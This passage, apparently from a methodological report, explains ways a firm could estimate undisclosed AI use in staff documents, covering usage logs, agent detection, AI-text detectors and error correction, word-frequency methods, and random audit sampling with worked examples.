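She wouldn't show up in billing records either, unless she paid for the account and claimed the money back. A free account produces no invoice, however much someone uses it for work. Epoch AI's *AI is a common workplace tool* (2026) describes a March 2026 survey of 2,021 American adults. Among employed people who had used AI in the past week, 38% of those on free tiers used it at least as much for work as for personal tasks. The share was 58% among those who paid for it themselves and 76% among those whose employer paid.

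| Record | What it counts | What an entry could mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Web proxy log | Connections to AI services | A drafted memo, a quick question or a forgotten tab |
| Company sign-in log | Logins under a company identity | An hour of drafting, or a look around |
| The AI tool's own log | Sessions or prompts | Ten prompts for one memo, or one prompt for ten |
| Software inventory | Installed programs | A tool in daily use, or one that nobody has opened |
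| Bills and expense claims | Licences or payments | Heavy use, or a subscription nobody cancelled |

Each prompt is an actual use of AI, but counting prompts doesn't measure how many documents staff produce with it. Netskope, which sells software for monitoring and controlling cloud traffic, reports in its 2026 *Cloud and Threat Report* that staff at a typical organisation went from sending 3,000 prompts a month to 18,000 within a year, while the number of users tripled. According to Akamai's *Enterprise AI Usage Risk Report 2026*, the average workplace conversation with AI has about five prompts, but the longest 5% have at least 18. The sixfold rise in prompts may therefore come from more documents or from more revisions of the same ones.

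### Detecting AI agents on company computers

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions on the user's computer, such as editing files or running commands. In November 2026, Canale and Soulis tested whether software could find unsanctioned agents on Windows computers (*Detecting Shadow AI*, 2026).

They divide agents and related tools into nine classes:

- coding agents that run from a command line
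- desktop agents
- code editors built around AI
- AI assistants added to ordinary code editors
- programs that run a model on the computer itself
- AI browsers and browser extensions
- developers' frameworks for building agents
- home-made agents
- supporting infrastructure, such as the servers that connect agents to tools

They also distinguish six kinds of evidence: a program's identity, current activity, network connections, installation records, settings, and traces of past use. On the test computer, the commercial agent Claude Code left all six. A short home-made script that behaved like an agent left only two, a connection to an AI service and the commands it was running.

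Those two signs are ambiguous by themselves. An agent keeps a connection open and runs commands, but so does a program that downloads and installs software. Canale and Soulis call an ordinary program that behaves exactly like an agent its "behavioural twin". A detector that looks only at behaviour has to flag both or neither. Their program, Agent Detector, therefore first checks whether a program is connected to a known AI service, using a catalogue of 39 tools and 184 entries for AI services. It then checks whether the program also runs commands. It doesn't read prompts or documents. When it finds an unapproved agent, it asks the user to acknowledge a notice but doesn't block anything.

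For the test, Canale and Soulis wrote 12 imitation agents, most of which contacted real AI services with invalid keys while running harmless commands. They also ran nine ordinary workloads, three of which were behavioural twins of the agents. They ran everything on one laptop, five times with a standard user's rights and five times with an administrator's, and counted the result that occurred in most runs.

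| Detector | Agents caught, of 12 | Ordinary workloads wrongly flagged, of 9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| List of known program names | 0 | 0 |
| Behaviour only, narrow rule | 9 | 4 |
| Behaviour only, broad rule | 10 | 4 |
| Agent Detector, standard user | 12 | 0 |
| Agent Detector, administrator | 11 | 0 |

The comparison supports the argument about twins, since both behaviour rules flagged all three. It is much weaker evidence of how Agent Detector would perform in a firm. Canale and Soulis had corrected the program after earlier versions failed on four of these agents and one of these workloads. Two of the 12 agents turned up in only three of the five standard-user runs. And with only nine workloads, finding no false alarms is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about a third.

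The test also scanned each agent within seconds of its start, whereas the program would normally scan once an hour. In a separate trial with an agent that connected only occasionally, 15 of 40 randomly timed scans found it. The researchers propose a field study to measure how the program performs on a real workforce.

Even a perfect version of Agent Detector would miss the analyst's memo. The program is designed to skip browsers because proxy logs already cover them. It also reports one finding per tool and user, however many documents that user produced. On the test laptop, the administrator scan listed as active two background services that run even when nobody is using the application. A firm can use such a program to learn which tools its AI log omits, but not to count documents.

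### How much AI use goes through personal accounts

The largest recent measurements of personal accounts come from companies that sell security products or services, and a high figure helps them sell. But their data have the advantage of coming from monitored computers rather than from people's answers.

| Source | Period | What it counts | Share on personal accounts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) | October 2024 to November 2025 | People using AI on company devices | 67% |
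| Netskope | 2025 | People using AI | 47%, down from 78% |
| Akamai | Published 2026 | Conversations with AI | 47% |

Netskope counts people and Akamai counts conversations, so their matching figures of 47% are a coincidence. Netskope also found that 62% of users had a company-managed account and 9% switched between company and personal accounts. So about 38% used only personal accounts and 53% used only company ones.

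Akamai's data, which come from LayerX, a browser security firm it has bought, show that people use AI unevenly. The average user had 36 conversations, while the most active 5% had at least 144 each, so they accounted for at least a fifth of all conversations. If these users moved to company accounts, the share of conversations on personal accounts could fall sharply while the share of people with a personal account hardly changed.

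A company email address doesn't guarantee a company licence either. According to Akamai's chart, 14.4% of the conversations under a company identity ran on personal licences. Only about 45% of all conversations therefore used a licence the employer managed. A firm that logged AI use from those licences alone would miss the rest.

Verizon's higher figure is harder to reconcile with Netskope's. Netskope's share fell by 31 points in a year, so it depends heavily on which months are measured, but Verizon's fell only slightly from its previous report. The two companies probably monitor different kinds of organisation.

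None of these percentages is the hidden share. Some of the conversations have nothing to do with work, and somebody who drafts a memo with AI on a personal account may still disclose it to the firm. Verizon's press release also changed the meaning of a figure in its own report. The report found that 45% of employees regularly used AI on company devices, "authorized or not", up from 15%. *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), the press release, states that use of unapproved AI had tripled to 45%. A compliance officer who relied on it would wrongly count regular users of the firm's licensed assistant as using unapproved AI.

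### Private devices and built-in AI

Company records cover only company equipment. In *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues, 2026), senior staff at 27 Australian communications, energy and water organisations described what their monitoring could and couldn't detect. At one organisation, the software that checks for sensitive data leaving the organisation had raised over 1,300 alerts in a month. But several interviewees pointed out that monitoring doesn't cover people working at home or using AI on the phones they carry.

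They also described suppliers switching on AI features inside software the organisation had already approved. When a word processor drafts a paragraph, the network log may show only that somebody used the word processor. Digiworld News' *Always-on AI puts European data governance under pressure* reports Netskope's finding that 64% of users in Europe use AI applications directly, while 95% use applications with AI features built in. The 95% is an upper limit on the use of built-in AI, since many of those people may never use the features.

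### Matching AI use to documents

A firm has to connect each recorded visit to an AI service with a document. The example firm has 8,000 unlogged documents from the quarter, and its document system records who edited each one and when. The firm could mark a document as matched if its author's computer contacted an AI service while the document was open or in the hour before. Suppose 2,400 documents match and 5,600 don't.

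Many matches between AI use and written work will be coincidences, because people who use AI all day will have used it around the time they wrote almost anything. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (2026) handles a similar problem in home browsing data by comparing what people browsed around their ChatGPT use with what similar households that never use ChatGPT browsed. For general comparisons, it also matches the day of the week and the time of day. In that data, YouTube, Facebook and some shopping sites were unusually rare around ChatGPT use.

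The example firm could run its own check by pairing each document with the author's AI visits from exactly one week earlier. Those visits can't have contributed to most of the documents. If 1,500 documents still match, coincidence probably accounts for more than half of the original 2,400 matches.

The next step is to find out how often AI wrote a substantial part of a matched document. The firm draws 200 matched documents at random, asks their authors about each one with a promise of no penalty, and looks at the version history for large blocks of pasted text. It does the same for 200 unmatched documents. Suppose AI produced 30% of the matched sample and 5% of the unmatched sample:

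hidden documents = (2,400 × 0.30) + (5,600 × 0.05) = 720 + 280 = 1,000

With the 2,000 documents in the log, that makes a hidden share of one third. The margin of error is about 220 documents either way, so the hidden share could be from 28% to 38%.

Without the samples, the firm could overestimate or underestimate the hidden share. If it counted all 2,400 matches as hidden work, it would report a hidden share of 55%, wrongly including the memo from the colleague who asked a chatbot about tariff codes and then wrote the text himself. If it checked the matches but ignored the unmatched documents, it would find only 720 and report 26%, because it would miss drafts from phones, drafts from the week before and text from built-in AI features.

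A wider time window would catch more of the real cases but also more coincidences. But as long as the firm samples both groups, the choice of window affects only the margin of error and doesn't bias the estimate.

False answers bias the estimate. If the employees who wrote a third of the AI documents in both samples denied using AI, and the version history didn't show it, the firm would estimate 667 hidden documents and a hidden share of 25%. If the licensed assistant's log keeps the text of each reply, the firm could identify some of these cases by comparing the replies with the documents. It can also use the matches as one of two incomplete lists for estimating a total.

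### Whether monitoring is worth its costs

The main reason to use records is that they can capture AI use by people who would lie about it in a survey, which matters most where a firm has banned AI. Many of the leaders whom Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues interviewed also preferred monitoring to blocking. Monitoring showed them which tools staff wanted and gave them a reason to talk to staff about approved ones.

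But records may add little precision. If the example firm ignored them and checked 400 of the 8,000 documents at random, its margin of error would be about 250 documents instead of 220. A match that separated AI documents from other work more cleanly would help more. With a match this rough, the firm would be collecting data on 200 people's working days for a very small gain in precision.

That collection is intrusive even if nobody reads a prompt. Canale and Soulis acknowledge that hourly findings about a person form a timeline of when that person works with an agent. Matching is more intrusive because it links the timeline to named documents. The firm could limit the harm by matching records for a single quarter, having someone outside management run the match, and deleting everything except the totals.

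European law restricts such monitoring. As Canale and Soulis explain, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires an employer to have a legal basis, collect no more than it needs and inform staff. It also requires an impact assessment where the risk to employees is likely to be high. The employer can rarely rely on consent, because employees aren't free to refuse. In France, a business with at least 50 employees must also consult its works council first, so the example firm would have to if it were French. According to Microsoft's guidance, its own agent discovery tool scans devices silently and without notifying users. An employer in France would still have to tell employees about the tool before using it to collect their personal information.

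Evidence on how monitoring affects trust is limited. Some of the Australian leaders warned that heavy restrictions could damage trust, but they were mostly talking about blocking rather than monitoring, and they were not the staff whose computers the organisation monitors.

Several of the leaders also believed that bans push AI use onto personal devices, where, one said, "we can't see it at all and we can't have those conversations". This is plausible, but leaders can't report how much of this use there is if they can't see it. Only one of the 27 organisations reported no unsanctioned use. It credited early and comprehensive blocking, but its records would look the same if everyone had switched to using AI on their phones.

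Netskope considers blocking very effective because the average organisation's staff used only eight AI applications, up from six a year earlier, while the number of applications Netskope tracks rose from 317 to more than 1,600. However, the figures for staff use cover only traffic that Netskope can monitor, which weakens them as evidence.

A firm could check its own samples for a shift to personal devices. If matched documents became rarer after monitoring began, while the AI-produced share of the unmatched sample rose from 5% to 12%, some of the use would probably have moved to places the records don't cover.

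## Estimating AI use from the finished work

A memo drafted with AI on a phone leaves no trace in a firm's network records, but the finished text still reaches the document system, and its wording may reveal the AI use. Scientific publishing is the best-measured case because journals have text from before and after ChatGPT, many ask authors to declare AI use, and several teams have tested papers for signs of it.

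### The cancer journals study

In *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, Evanko and Di Natale ran an AI detector on 46,500 abstracts submitted to ten journals of the American Association for Cancer Research between 2021 and 2024. They also tested methods sections and peer reviewers' comments.

The oldest manuscripts provided a check on the detector. People almost certainly wrote nearly everything submitted before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so any flag on that text is a false positive.

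| Text | Flagged, 2021 to September 2022 | Flagged, 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Abstracts | 0.22% | 23% |
| Methods sections | 0.07% | 10% |
| Reviewers' comments | 0.03% | 4.8% |

At the old error rate, only about 26 of the 2,749 abstracts flagged in 2024 would be false alarms. The rise is far too large to be explained by detector errors, unless scientists' own writing style has changed a great deal. The share varied by journal, from 12% to 33% of abstracts.

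In late 2023 the journals banned reviewers from using generative AI. The number of flagged reviews fell from 46 to 34 in the last quarter of that year and then began to climb again. Evanko and Di Natale describe the fall as more than 50%, but these counts show a 26% fall, which could easily be due to chance.

The detector could not distinguish text that AI generated from text that it translated or edited. An oncologist in Osaka who writes an abstract in Japanese and has AI translate it may get the same flag as one who gives AI a table of results and asks for an abstract. Authors at institutions in English-speaking countries were less than half as likely as others to be flagged, which suggests that translation and polishing account for a good part of the total. The 23% is the share of abstracts with AI wording, and the share in which AI did a substantial part of the work is probably lower.

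### How many authors declare it

The JAMA Network, a group of American medical journals, began in 2023 to require every author to answer a question about AI use. Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues, in *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI*, counted the answers for 82,829 manuscripts submitted to 13 of the network's journals between September 2023 and May 2025. Only 2.7% declared any use, though the rate rose from 1.6% to 4.2% over the period. Half of the declared uses were for language and editing, and 8.2% were for drafting content. The rate was similar in one ophthalmology journal, where *Lexical Diffusion* found declarations in 28 of 633 research articles (4.4%) between January 2024 and May 2026.

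When the same set of manuscripts has both a flagged share and a declared share, subtraction gives a minimum for undeclared use. Even if the detector flagged every declared manuscript, the rest of the flagged ones must be undeclared:

undeclared share of flagged work ≥ (flagged share − declared share) ÷ flagged share

If authors at the cancer journals had declared AI use at JAMA's latest rate of 4.2%, at least 82% of the flagged abstracts would have had no declaration. At the 7.2% rate of JAMA authors from Taiwan, the highest for any country, the minimum would be 69%. JAMA and the cancer journals have different authors, so the calculation only indicates the likely size of the undeclared share.

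In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) checked the same articles for both AI text and disclosure. They ran the commercial detector Pangram on 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online in the summer of 2025, and it classified 9.1% as partly or wholly AI-generated. They then read 200 of the flagged articles and found that only seven disclosed AI use. Some of the researchers work for Pangram's maker, which benefits if people trust the detector, but the disclosure count came from reading the articles.

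Those articles did not disclose AI use to readers, but the editors may have known about it. Some publishers probably set up the AI systems themselves, since weather reports had the highest AI scores of any topic. The newspapers' own AI logs, if they keep any, could therefore be much more complete than one would infer from the 3.5% disclosure rate.

Authors' own accounts suggest less undisclosed use. Times Higher Education's *Researchers ‘not fully disclosing’ AI use, OUP survey reveals* (2026) reports that nearly half of journal authors in an Oxford University Press survey did not acknowledge the full extent of their AI use. That figure depends on whether authors admit to incomplete disclosure and on what they think they should have disclosed.

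### Whether journal policies make a difference

*Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) covers 5,114 leading journals and 5.2 million papers published between January 2021 and June 2025. In January 2025, 3,556 of the journals required authors to disclose AI use, 27 banned it, two allowed it without disclosure, and 1,529 had no policy. Signs of AI in the abstracts grew just as fast in journals with a policy as in those without one.

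He and Bu also searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 for statements that the authors had used AI for writing. They found 76, about 0.1%. The rate had reached 0.43% by the first quarter of 2025, when the estimated share of AI writing was about 40 times as high.

About two thirds of the 76 declarations appeared in journals with AI policies, which made up about 70% of all the journals. Unless journals with policies publish unusually few papers, their authors were no more likely than others to declare AI use in print.

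Wang objected that the study doesn't establish when each journal adopted its policy, so it can't show what the policy changed. *Reply to Wang* (He and Bu, 2026) answers that the study was not meant to estimate the effect of adopting a policy. The study's claim is that policies are common, AI writing has kept growing, and public disclosure is still rare. The reply also agrees that the study's search misses declarations made in a cover letter or submission form.

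That omission may explain part of the difference between 0.1% here and 2.7% at JAMA. JAMA also made authors answer a question, which is likely another reason, whereas many journals rely on authors to remember the rule and write a statement. The example firm's tick box is more like a rule that authors have to remember, since they can save a document without looking at the box. A compulsory yes-or-no question would probably bring more of the hidden work into the log, but judging by JAMA's figures, most of that work would still go unrecorded.

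Some of the undeclared papers may have broken no rule. The word-frequency method that He and Bu used can't distinguish polishing from drafting, and some journals exempt light editing. Alex Glynn, a data scientist at the University of Louisville, told The Scientist that publishers should drop such exemptions because light editing has no clear boundary (Bradford, *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use*). Glynn rejected He and Bu's description of non-disclosure as caution, saying "I would describe it as a lie".

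### Correcting for an imperfect detector

The share of documents that a detector flags is rarely the share that AI produced, because the detector misses some AI text and flags some human text. Its sensitivity is the share of AI-produced items it flags, and its specificity is the share of human-made items it leaves unflagged. The false positive rate is 1 minus the specificity. If a firm knows both numbers, it can work backwards from the flagged share:

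true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists use the same correction, called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

Suppose the example firm runs a detector on its 8,000 unlogged documents and gets 870 flags, or 10.875%. If the sensitivity is 0.80 and the specificity 0.99:

true share = (0.10875 + 0.99 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.09875 ÷ 0.79 = 12.5%

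Undisclosed AI use accounts for 1,000 documents. The detector flags 800 of them and misses 200, and it wrongly flags 70 of the 7,000 that people wrote without AI. Adding the 2,000 documents with logged AI use brings the AI total to 3,000, so the hidden share is one third.

The estimate depends on the accuracy of the two error rates, so a firm shouldn't rely on the vendor's figures alone. Russell and colleagues cite two false positive rates for Pangram, 0.001% on news text as reported by its maker and 0.08% from an independent test. They also mention that Evanko and Di Natale used Pangram, which would make 0.22% its rate for cancer abstracts. All three rates are low, but the highest is more than 200 times the lowest.

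In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) independently tested four detectors on text of different lengths, on different topics and from different AI models. Pangram almost never mistook human text for AI text or the reverse, and it was the only detector that could keep false positives to 0.5% or less and still detect AI text accurately. The commercial detectors did better than the open-source one, but the results of Pangram's rivals varied more on passages under 50 words and on text altered by a "humanizer", a tool for disguising AI writing. A firm that picks the cheapest detector therefore can't assume it will perform as well as Pangram did.

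The example firm can measure both rates on its own documents. To measure specificity, it can run the detector on 1,000 documents that staff finished before November 2022. If the detector flags ten, the estimated specificity is 0.99, but with this sample size the actual false positive rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.8%. The estimate of hidden documents would then range from about 920 to 1,050.

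Sensitivity is harder to measure. If the detector flags 320 of 400 documents from the firm's AI log, its sensitivity for logged work is 0.80. But workers who hide AI use may edit the draft more heavily than those who declare it. If the sensitivity for hidden work were 0.60, the same 870 flags would mean about 1,340 hidden documents and a hidden share of 40%.

### When AI use is rare

A small error in the assumed specificity distorts the estimate little when AI use is common but a lot when it is rare. Suppose the example firm's sensitivity is still 0.80, but it believes the specificity is 0.99 when it is really 0.98.

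| AI documents among the 8,000 | Flags the firm would see | Firm's estimate | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 940 | 1,089 | 9% too high |
| 80 | 222 | 180 | 125% too high |

Both rows have about the same number of extra false alarms because most of the documents in each are human-written. In the second row, the extra false alarms outnumber the AI documents that the detector catches. Using too low a specificity in the formula makes the estimated share too low instead, and can even make it negative. If all 8,000 of the firm's documents were human-written, a specificity of 0.99 would lead it to expect 80 flags. If it got only 60, the sensible conclusion would be that hidden AI writing is too rare for this detector to measure.

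Individual flags are also less reliable when AI use is rare. In the worked example, 70 of the 870 flagged documents, or 8%, would be human work. If only 80 of the 8,000 documents were AI-produced, a detector with a specificity of 0.99 would flag about 143, of which 79 would be human work, so a manager who confronted the author of each flagged document would be wrong more than half the time.

Such a mistake can lose someone a job. NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026) describes Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter with more than 20 years' experience, who sent a writing sample to a prospective client. The client replied that several detectors had flagged the sample as machine-generated, though McGraw says she wrote every word.

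Two detectors can also produce similar totals while flagging different items. Russell and colleagues ran a second detector, GPTZero, on 500 articles that Pangram had classified as AI-generated and 500 that it had classified as human. GPTZero gave the same classification for 78.4% of the first group and 98.4% of the second. If those rates held for the whole newspaper collection, GPTZero would flag about 8.6% of articles, close to Pangram's 9.1%. But Pangram had classified about one in six of those articles as human.

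### Mixing human and AI word frequencies

Researchers can estimate the AI share of a large collection without classifying individual documents. One way is to treat the collection as a mixture of human and AI text and find the proportions that best fit its word frequencies.

Suppose the word "pivotal" appears in 1% of sentences people wrote before ChatGPT and in 9% of sentences an AI model wrote on the same subjects. If it appears in 3% of this year's sentences, the AI share is (3 − 1) ÷ (9 − 1), or 25%. One word is a poor guide, since a fashion for "pivotal" among human writers would give the same result. The method therefore uses many words and finds the AI share that makes their combined frequencies most likely. He and Bu, for example, used all the adjectives in each group of abstracts.

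Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, applied the method to business and government text. They estimated the share of sentences that AI had written or substantially changed:

| Text | Latest period | AI share of sentences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Company press releases on Newswire | To September 2024 | 23.8% |
| Company press releases on PRNewswire | To September 2024 | 16.5% |
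| Complaints to the US consumer finance regulator | To August 2024 | 17.7% |
| United Nations press releases | July to September 2024 | 13.7% |
| Job adverts from small firms founded after 2015 | October 2023 | 14.1% |
| Job adverts from small firms founded before 1980 | October 2023 | 4.0% |

These are the closest published results to ordinary office writing, but they are more than two years old. They also measure the share of sentences rather than documents. A 24% share could mean that AI wrote about a quarter of the releases from start to finish, or about a quarter of the sentences in every release. A log of AI use that counts documents would have very different totals in the two cases.

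Liang and colleagues tested the method on mixtures whose AI share they had set, and the results show that, like a detector, it is less reliable when the share is low. It estimated 27.3% for PRNewswire releases with a true share of 25%, but 5.7% when the true share was 2.5%. It also estimated 2.9% for a collection with no AI text, so an estimate of 3% from this method is compatible with zero.

The estimates rose quickly in 2023 and then levelled off. Perhaps everyone who wanted to use AI for these texts was doing so by then. Newer models may also have produced text that was harder to detect with this method, or people may have learned to edit the drafts. Liang and colleagues can't tell these explanations apart, and they suggest reading their figures as a minimum because the method misses heavily edited text.

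The mixture also needs a sample of AI text, which somebody has to produce. Liang, Potts and colleagues (2025) generated their own for a study of scientific papers, and the result depends on the model and prompts chosen. Two teams that tried this approach on computer science abstracts from early 2024 got estimates of 18% and 35%. A firm would have the same problem, since it doesn't know what its staff type into their chatbots.

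### Counting excess words

The other method needs no samples of AI-written text. It compares how often certain words appear now with how often they would appear if pre-ChatGPT trends had continued. Dmitry Kobak of the University of Tübingen and colleagues used it to identify 379 words, such as "delves" and "potential", whose use in biomedical abstracts had jumped by 2024. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) applies the latest version of the method to 1.2 million open-access papers.

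Their example is the word "these". In December 2025 it appeared in 50% of abstracts, against 33% on the old trend. The simplest conclusion is that AI had a hand in at least 17% of them. But an abstract that would have contained "these" anyway can't add to the excess, however much AI its author used. Only the other 67% can, so the minimum is higher:

minimum AI share = (0.50 − 0.33) ÷ (1 − 0.33) = 25%

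This calculation uses the detector correction formula again, treating the word as a crude detector with a false positive rate of 33%. Its sensitivity is unknown, so the calculation uses the highest possible value, 1. If the real sensitivity is lower, the true share is higher than this estimate.

Holzwarth and colleagues reduce that problem by using many marker words and counting papers that contain at least one. If the set of words is large enough, nearly every AI-assisted paper should contain one, so the assumed sensitivity of 1 is almost correct and the minimum is close to the actual share. In simulations with 100,000 documents a year, the estimate was always within two percentage points of the true share.

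By this method, AI helped write 52% of full papers in 2024, 77% in 2025 and 89% in December 2025. For 2024 abstracts, the new version gives a share of 31%, compared with 14% from Kobak's earlier version, which used the simple gap. Country estimates for 2025 range from 28% in the United Kingdom to 85% in South Korea.

The method depends on a guess about how people would write today if chatbots didn't exist, and that guess becomes less reliable each year. People who read a lot of AI text may pick up its vocabulary, which would make the estimate of AI use too high, while others avoid words known as signs of AI, which would make it too low. Holzwarth and colleagues believe both effects are smaller than the effect of AI editing itself, and cite a publisher's survey from mid-2025 in which over 70% of respondents said they used AI for help with writing.

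The hardest part for the example firm of 200 people would be establishing a baseline. Biomedical abstracts cover much the same subjects from year to year, but the firm might win a client in a new industry and start using new words, which the method would count as evidence of AI use.

### Why one estimate is 12% and another 77%

Two studies of biomedical papers from 2025 produced very different estimates. Holzwarth and colleagues found AI assistance in 77% of papers. Nanyang Technological University's *How Much of the Scientific Literature Is Generated by AI?* (2026) describes an analysis by Richard She, who ran Pangram on thousands of papers. Pangram classified at least one passage as AI-written in 12.4% of them.

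The two methods probably measured different things. Excess words can come from a paper that the author wrote herself and had a chatbot polish, and that paper counts as much as one that AI drafted. Pangram looks for passages that read as AI-written, and it has to leave doubtful cases unflagged to keep false accusations rare. Error in either method could also explain some of the gap, since nobody knows how these authors worked.

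The estimate also depends on the length of the text. The median full paper has about 5,000 words, which gives its writers many chances to use AI at least once. When Holzwarth and colleagues used one random 255-word passage from each December 2025 paper instead of the full paper, the estimate fell from 89% to 40%. It was 32% for passages from methods sections and 68% for passages from discussion sections.

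The example firm would have to choose the method that matches its threshold for counting a document as AI-produced. If the threshold is that AI wrote the first draft or a whole section, a detector like Pangram comes closer. If any AI help with the wording counts, the excess-words method would fit better, and the firm's hidden share would almost certainly be well above a third. The firm would then also have to log every email polished with AI as AI-produced work.

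### Editing, newer models and work without prose

Heavy editing lowers a detector's sensitivity, and translation can too. Russell and colleagues had AI translate 300 English articles into 12 languages, then tested the translations. AI scores fell by 13% on average, and translation hid AI use far more often than it created false signs of it. A firm that drafts in English and delivers in Vietnamese would do better to test the English version.

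New models may write in ways that a detector wasn't trained to recognize. Jabarian and Imas published their results in August 2025, and staff now use models that didn't exist then. The firm can keep its sensitivity figure current by repeating the test on recently logged documents. It can't update its specificity figure the same way, because that test relies on pre-2022 documents, which are human-written but will grow less like what its staff write now.

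All of these methods need prose. The example firm's output might include a spreadsheet whose formulas came from a chatbot, or a short program that sorts customs data. Word frequencies and detectors built for ordinary writing reveal little about either. The methods would also miss AI's influence on a decision if an employee asked a chatbot which of three suppliers to choose and then typed "Approved, go with the second" herself, because the file would contain only her own words.

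Confidentiality may limit testing even when the work is prose. Many detectors run on the vendor's servers, so testing 8,000 client documents could mean sending all of them to another company.

### Fabricated citations in court filings

Some AI use comes to light because of its mistakes. In the 2023 case *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a filing that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. A made-up decision is strong evidence of AI use because lawyers seldom invent cases themselves. Finding one doesn't require an AI detector, since anyone with a legal database can check whether the case exists.

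A count of court filings with AI-invented citations gives only a minimum for AI use in legal work. For a filing to be counted, the AI has to invent a source, the lawyer has to miss it, and an opponent or judge has to notice it and put it on record. Suppose that AI invents a citation in one of every 20 filings it helps to write, that lawyers catch four out of five of these, and that opponents or judges notice and record half of the rest. Then one AI-assisted filing in 200 would become a known case, and ten known cases would imply 2,000 AI-assisted filings.

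Nobody has reliable values for those three steps, so multiplying a count of known cases by 200, or by any other number, would be guesswork. The trend in known cases is hard to interpret for the same reason. The count will rise if judges start checking every citation, even if lawyers use AI no more than before, and it will fall if lawyers become more careful, even if they keep using AI.

Errors that people also make are weaker evidence of AI use. Russell and colleagues found unsupported claims in 41% of the newspaper articles classified as AI-generated, 8.2 times the rate in human-written ones, which puts the human rate at about 5%. An editor who flagged every article with such a claim would miss more than half of the AI-generated ones. People wrote about nine in ten of the articles overall, so more than half of the flagged articles would be human work.

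## Checking a random sample of finished work and comparing incomplete lists

A firm can pick a few hundred documents at random and find out how the author made each one, instead of using text tests to classify thousands of documents by their wording alone.

A compliance officer at the example firm has to draw her sample from a list that includes hidden AI work, such as the 10,000 documents the firm finished in the quarter. Hidden work has no entry in the firm's AI log, so she could examine all 2,000 documents in the log without finding any.

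Auditors face the same problem when they test whether a company's accounts are complete. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of American public companies. According to its sampling standard, *AS 2315*, an auditor can't detect omitted items by sampling the recorded ones. To look for unrecorded sales, the auditor might start from shipping documents and check whether each shipment was recorded as a sale. The example firm's document system can serve the same purpose as the shipping documents.

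### Drawing the sample

The procedure has five steps:

1. List every document the firm finished in the quarter, with its author and department.
2. Close the AI log for the quarter and set aside the documents in it.
3. Draw documents at random from the rest, department by department.
4. Find out how the author made each sampled document.
5. Scale up each department's result to all of its unlogged documents.

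The example firm has to close the log before it draws the random sample. *A Design and Analytic Strategy for Monitoring Disease Positivity and Case Characteristics* (2022) recommends the same order for adding a random sample to voluntary disease testing, because drawing the sample earlier could affect who volunteers. If the firm told authors in the middle of a quarter that it was checking their work, they would probably tick the AI box more often for the rest of the quarter.

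Sampling each department separately ensures that none is left out by chance. If the firm takes one document in 20 from every department, each sampled document represents 20. The firm might sample a larger share of a small department's documents to get a usable figure for that department. If it drew 100 of a legal team's 400 documents, each would represent only four, while 300 drawn from the other 7,600 would each represent about 25. The firm would have to scale up the two results separately and then add them.

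The PCAOB also lets auditors pick items haphazardly, as long as every item has an opportunity to be selected. The firm should use random numbers, because it can't calculate a margin of error for a haphazard sample.

### From 400 documents to 8,000

Suppose the firm draws 400 of its 8,000 unlogged documents and 50 prove to be AI-produced. That is 12.5%, which implies about 1,000 hidden documents and a hidden share of one third. The 95% margin of error is:

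1.96 × √(0.125 × 0.875 ÷ 400) = 0.032, or 3.2 percentage points

The firm therefore has between about 740 and 1,260 hidden documents, and its hidden share is between 27% and 39%. A different sample size would change the range:

| Documents examined | AI-produced | Range for hidden documents | Range for hidden share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 12 or 13 | 480 to 1,520 | 19% to 43% |
| 200 | 25 | 630 to 1,370 | 24% to 41% |
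| 400 | 50 | 740 to 1,260 | 27% to 39% |
| 800 | 100 | 820 to 1,180 | 29% to 37% |
| 1,600 | 200 | 870 to 1,130 | 30% to 36% |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many documents. If each document takes half an hour to examine, 400 take 200 hours and 1,600 take 800. A firm that only wants to know whether hidden AI use is a serious problem could stop at 100, since even the low end of that range is 480 documents with hidden use.

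These ranges are slightly too wide because the formula ignores the share of documents the firm has examined. Doerfler, Mao and colleagues (2025) correct for this in *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting*. Their adjustment would reduce the margin from 259 documents to 253 for a sample of 400, and from 130 to 116 for a sample of 1,600.

Finding no AI-produced documents among the 400 sampled would not rule out hidden AI use. As many as 60 of the 8,000 could still be AI-produced, because a sample of this size would miss all 60 about one time in 20.

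The log can contain mistakes too, such as when an author ticks the box after AI has corrected a comma. *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (Ge, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) addresses a similar problem in a cancer registry in the US state of Georgia. Some of the registry's reports that a patient's breast cancer had returned could be wrong, and other reports were missing. The researchers had staff review the medical records of 200 randomly chosen patients to estimate both errors. The example firm could likewise examine 100 logged documents. If five fell below its threshold, it would count only 1,900 of the 2,000 as AI-produced, and its total would be 2,900.

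### Drafts, version history and a talk with the author

If the analyst's memo on import rules came up in the sample, its version history would show most of the text arriving in a single paste. That wouldn't prove she used AI, because she could have pasted the text from her own notes or last year's memo. Steady typing doesn't rule out AI either, since an author can retype an AI draft from a phone. An examiner should look at the drafts and version history, record a provisional verdict, and then ask the author how she wrote the document.

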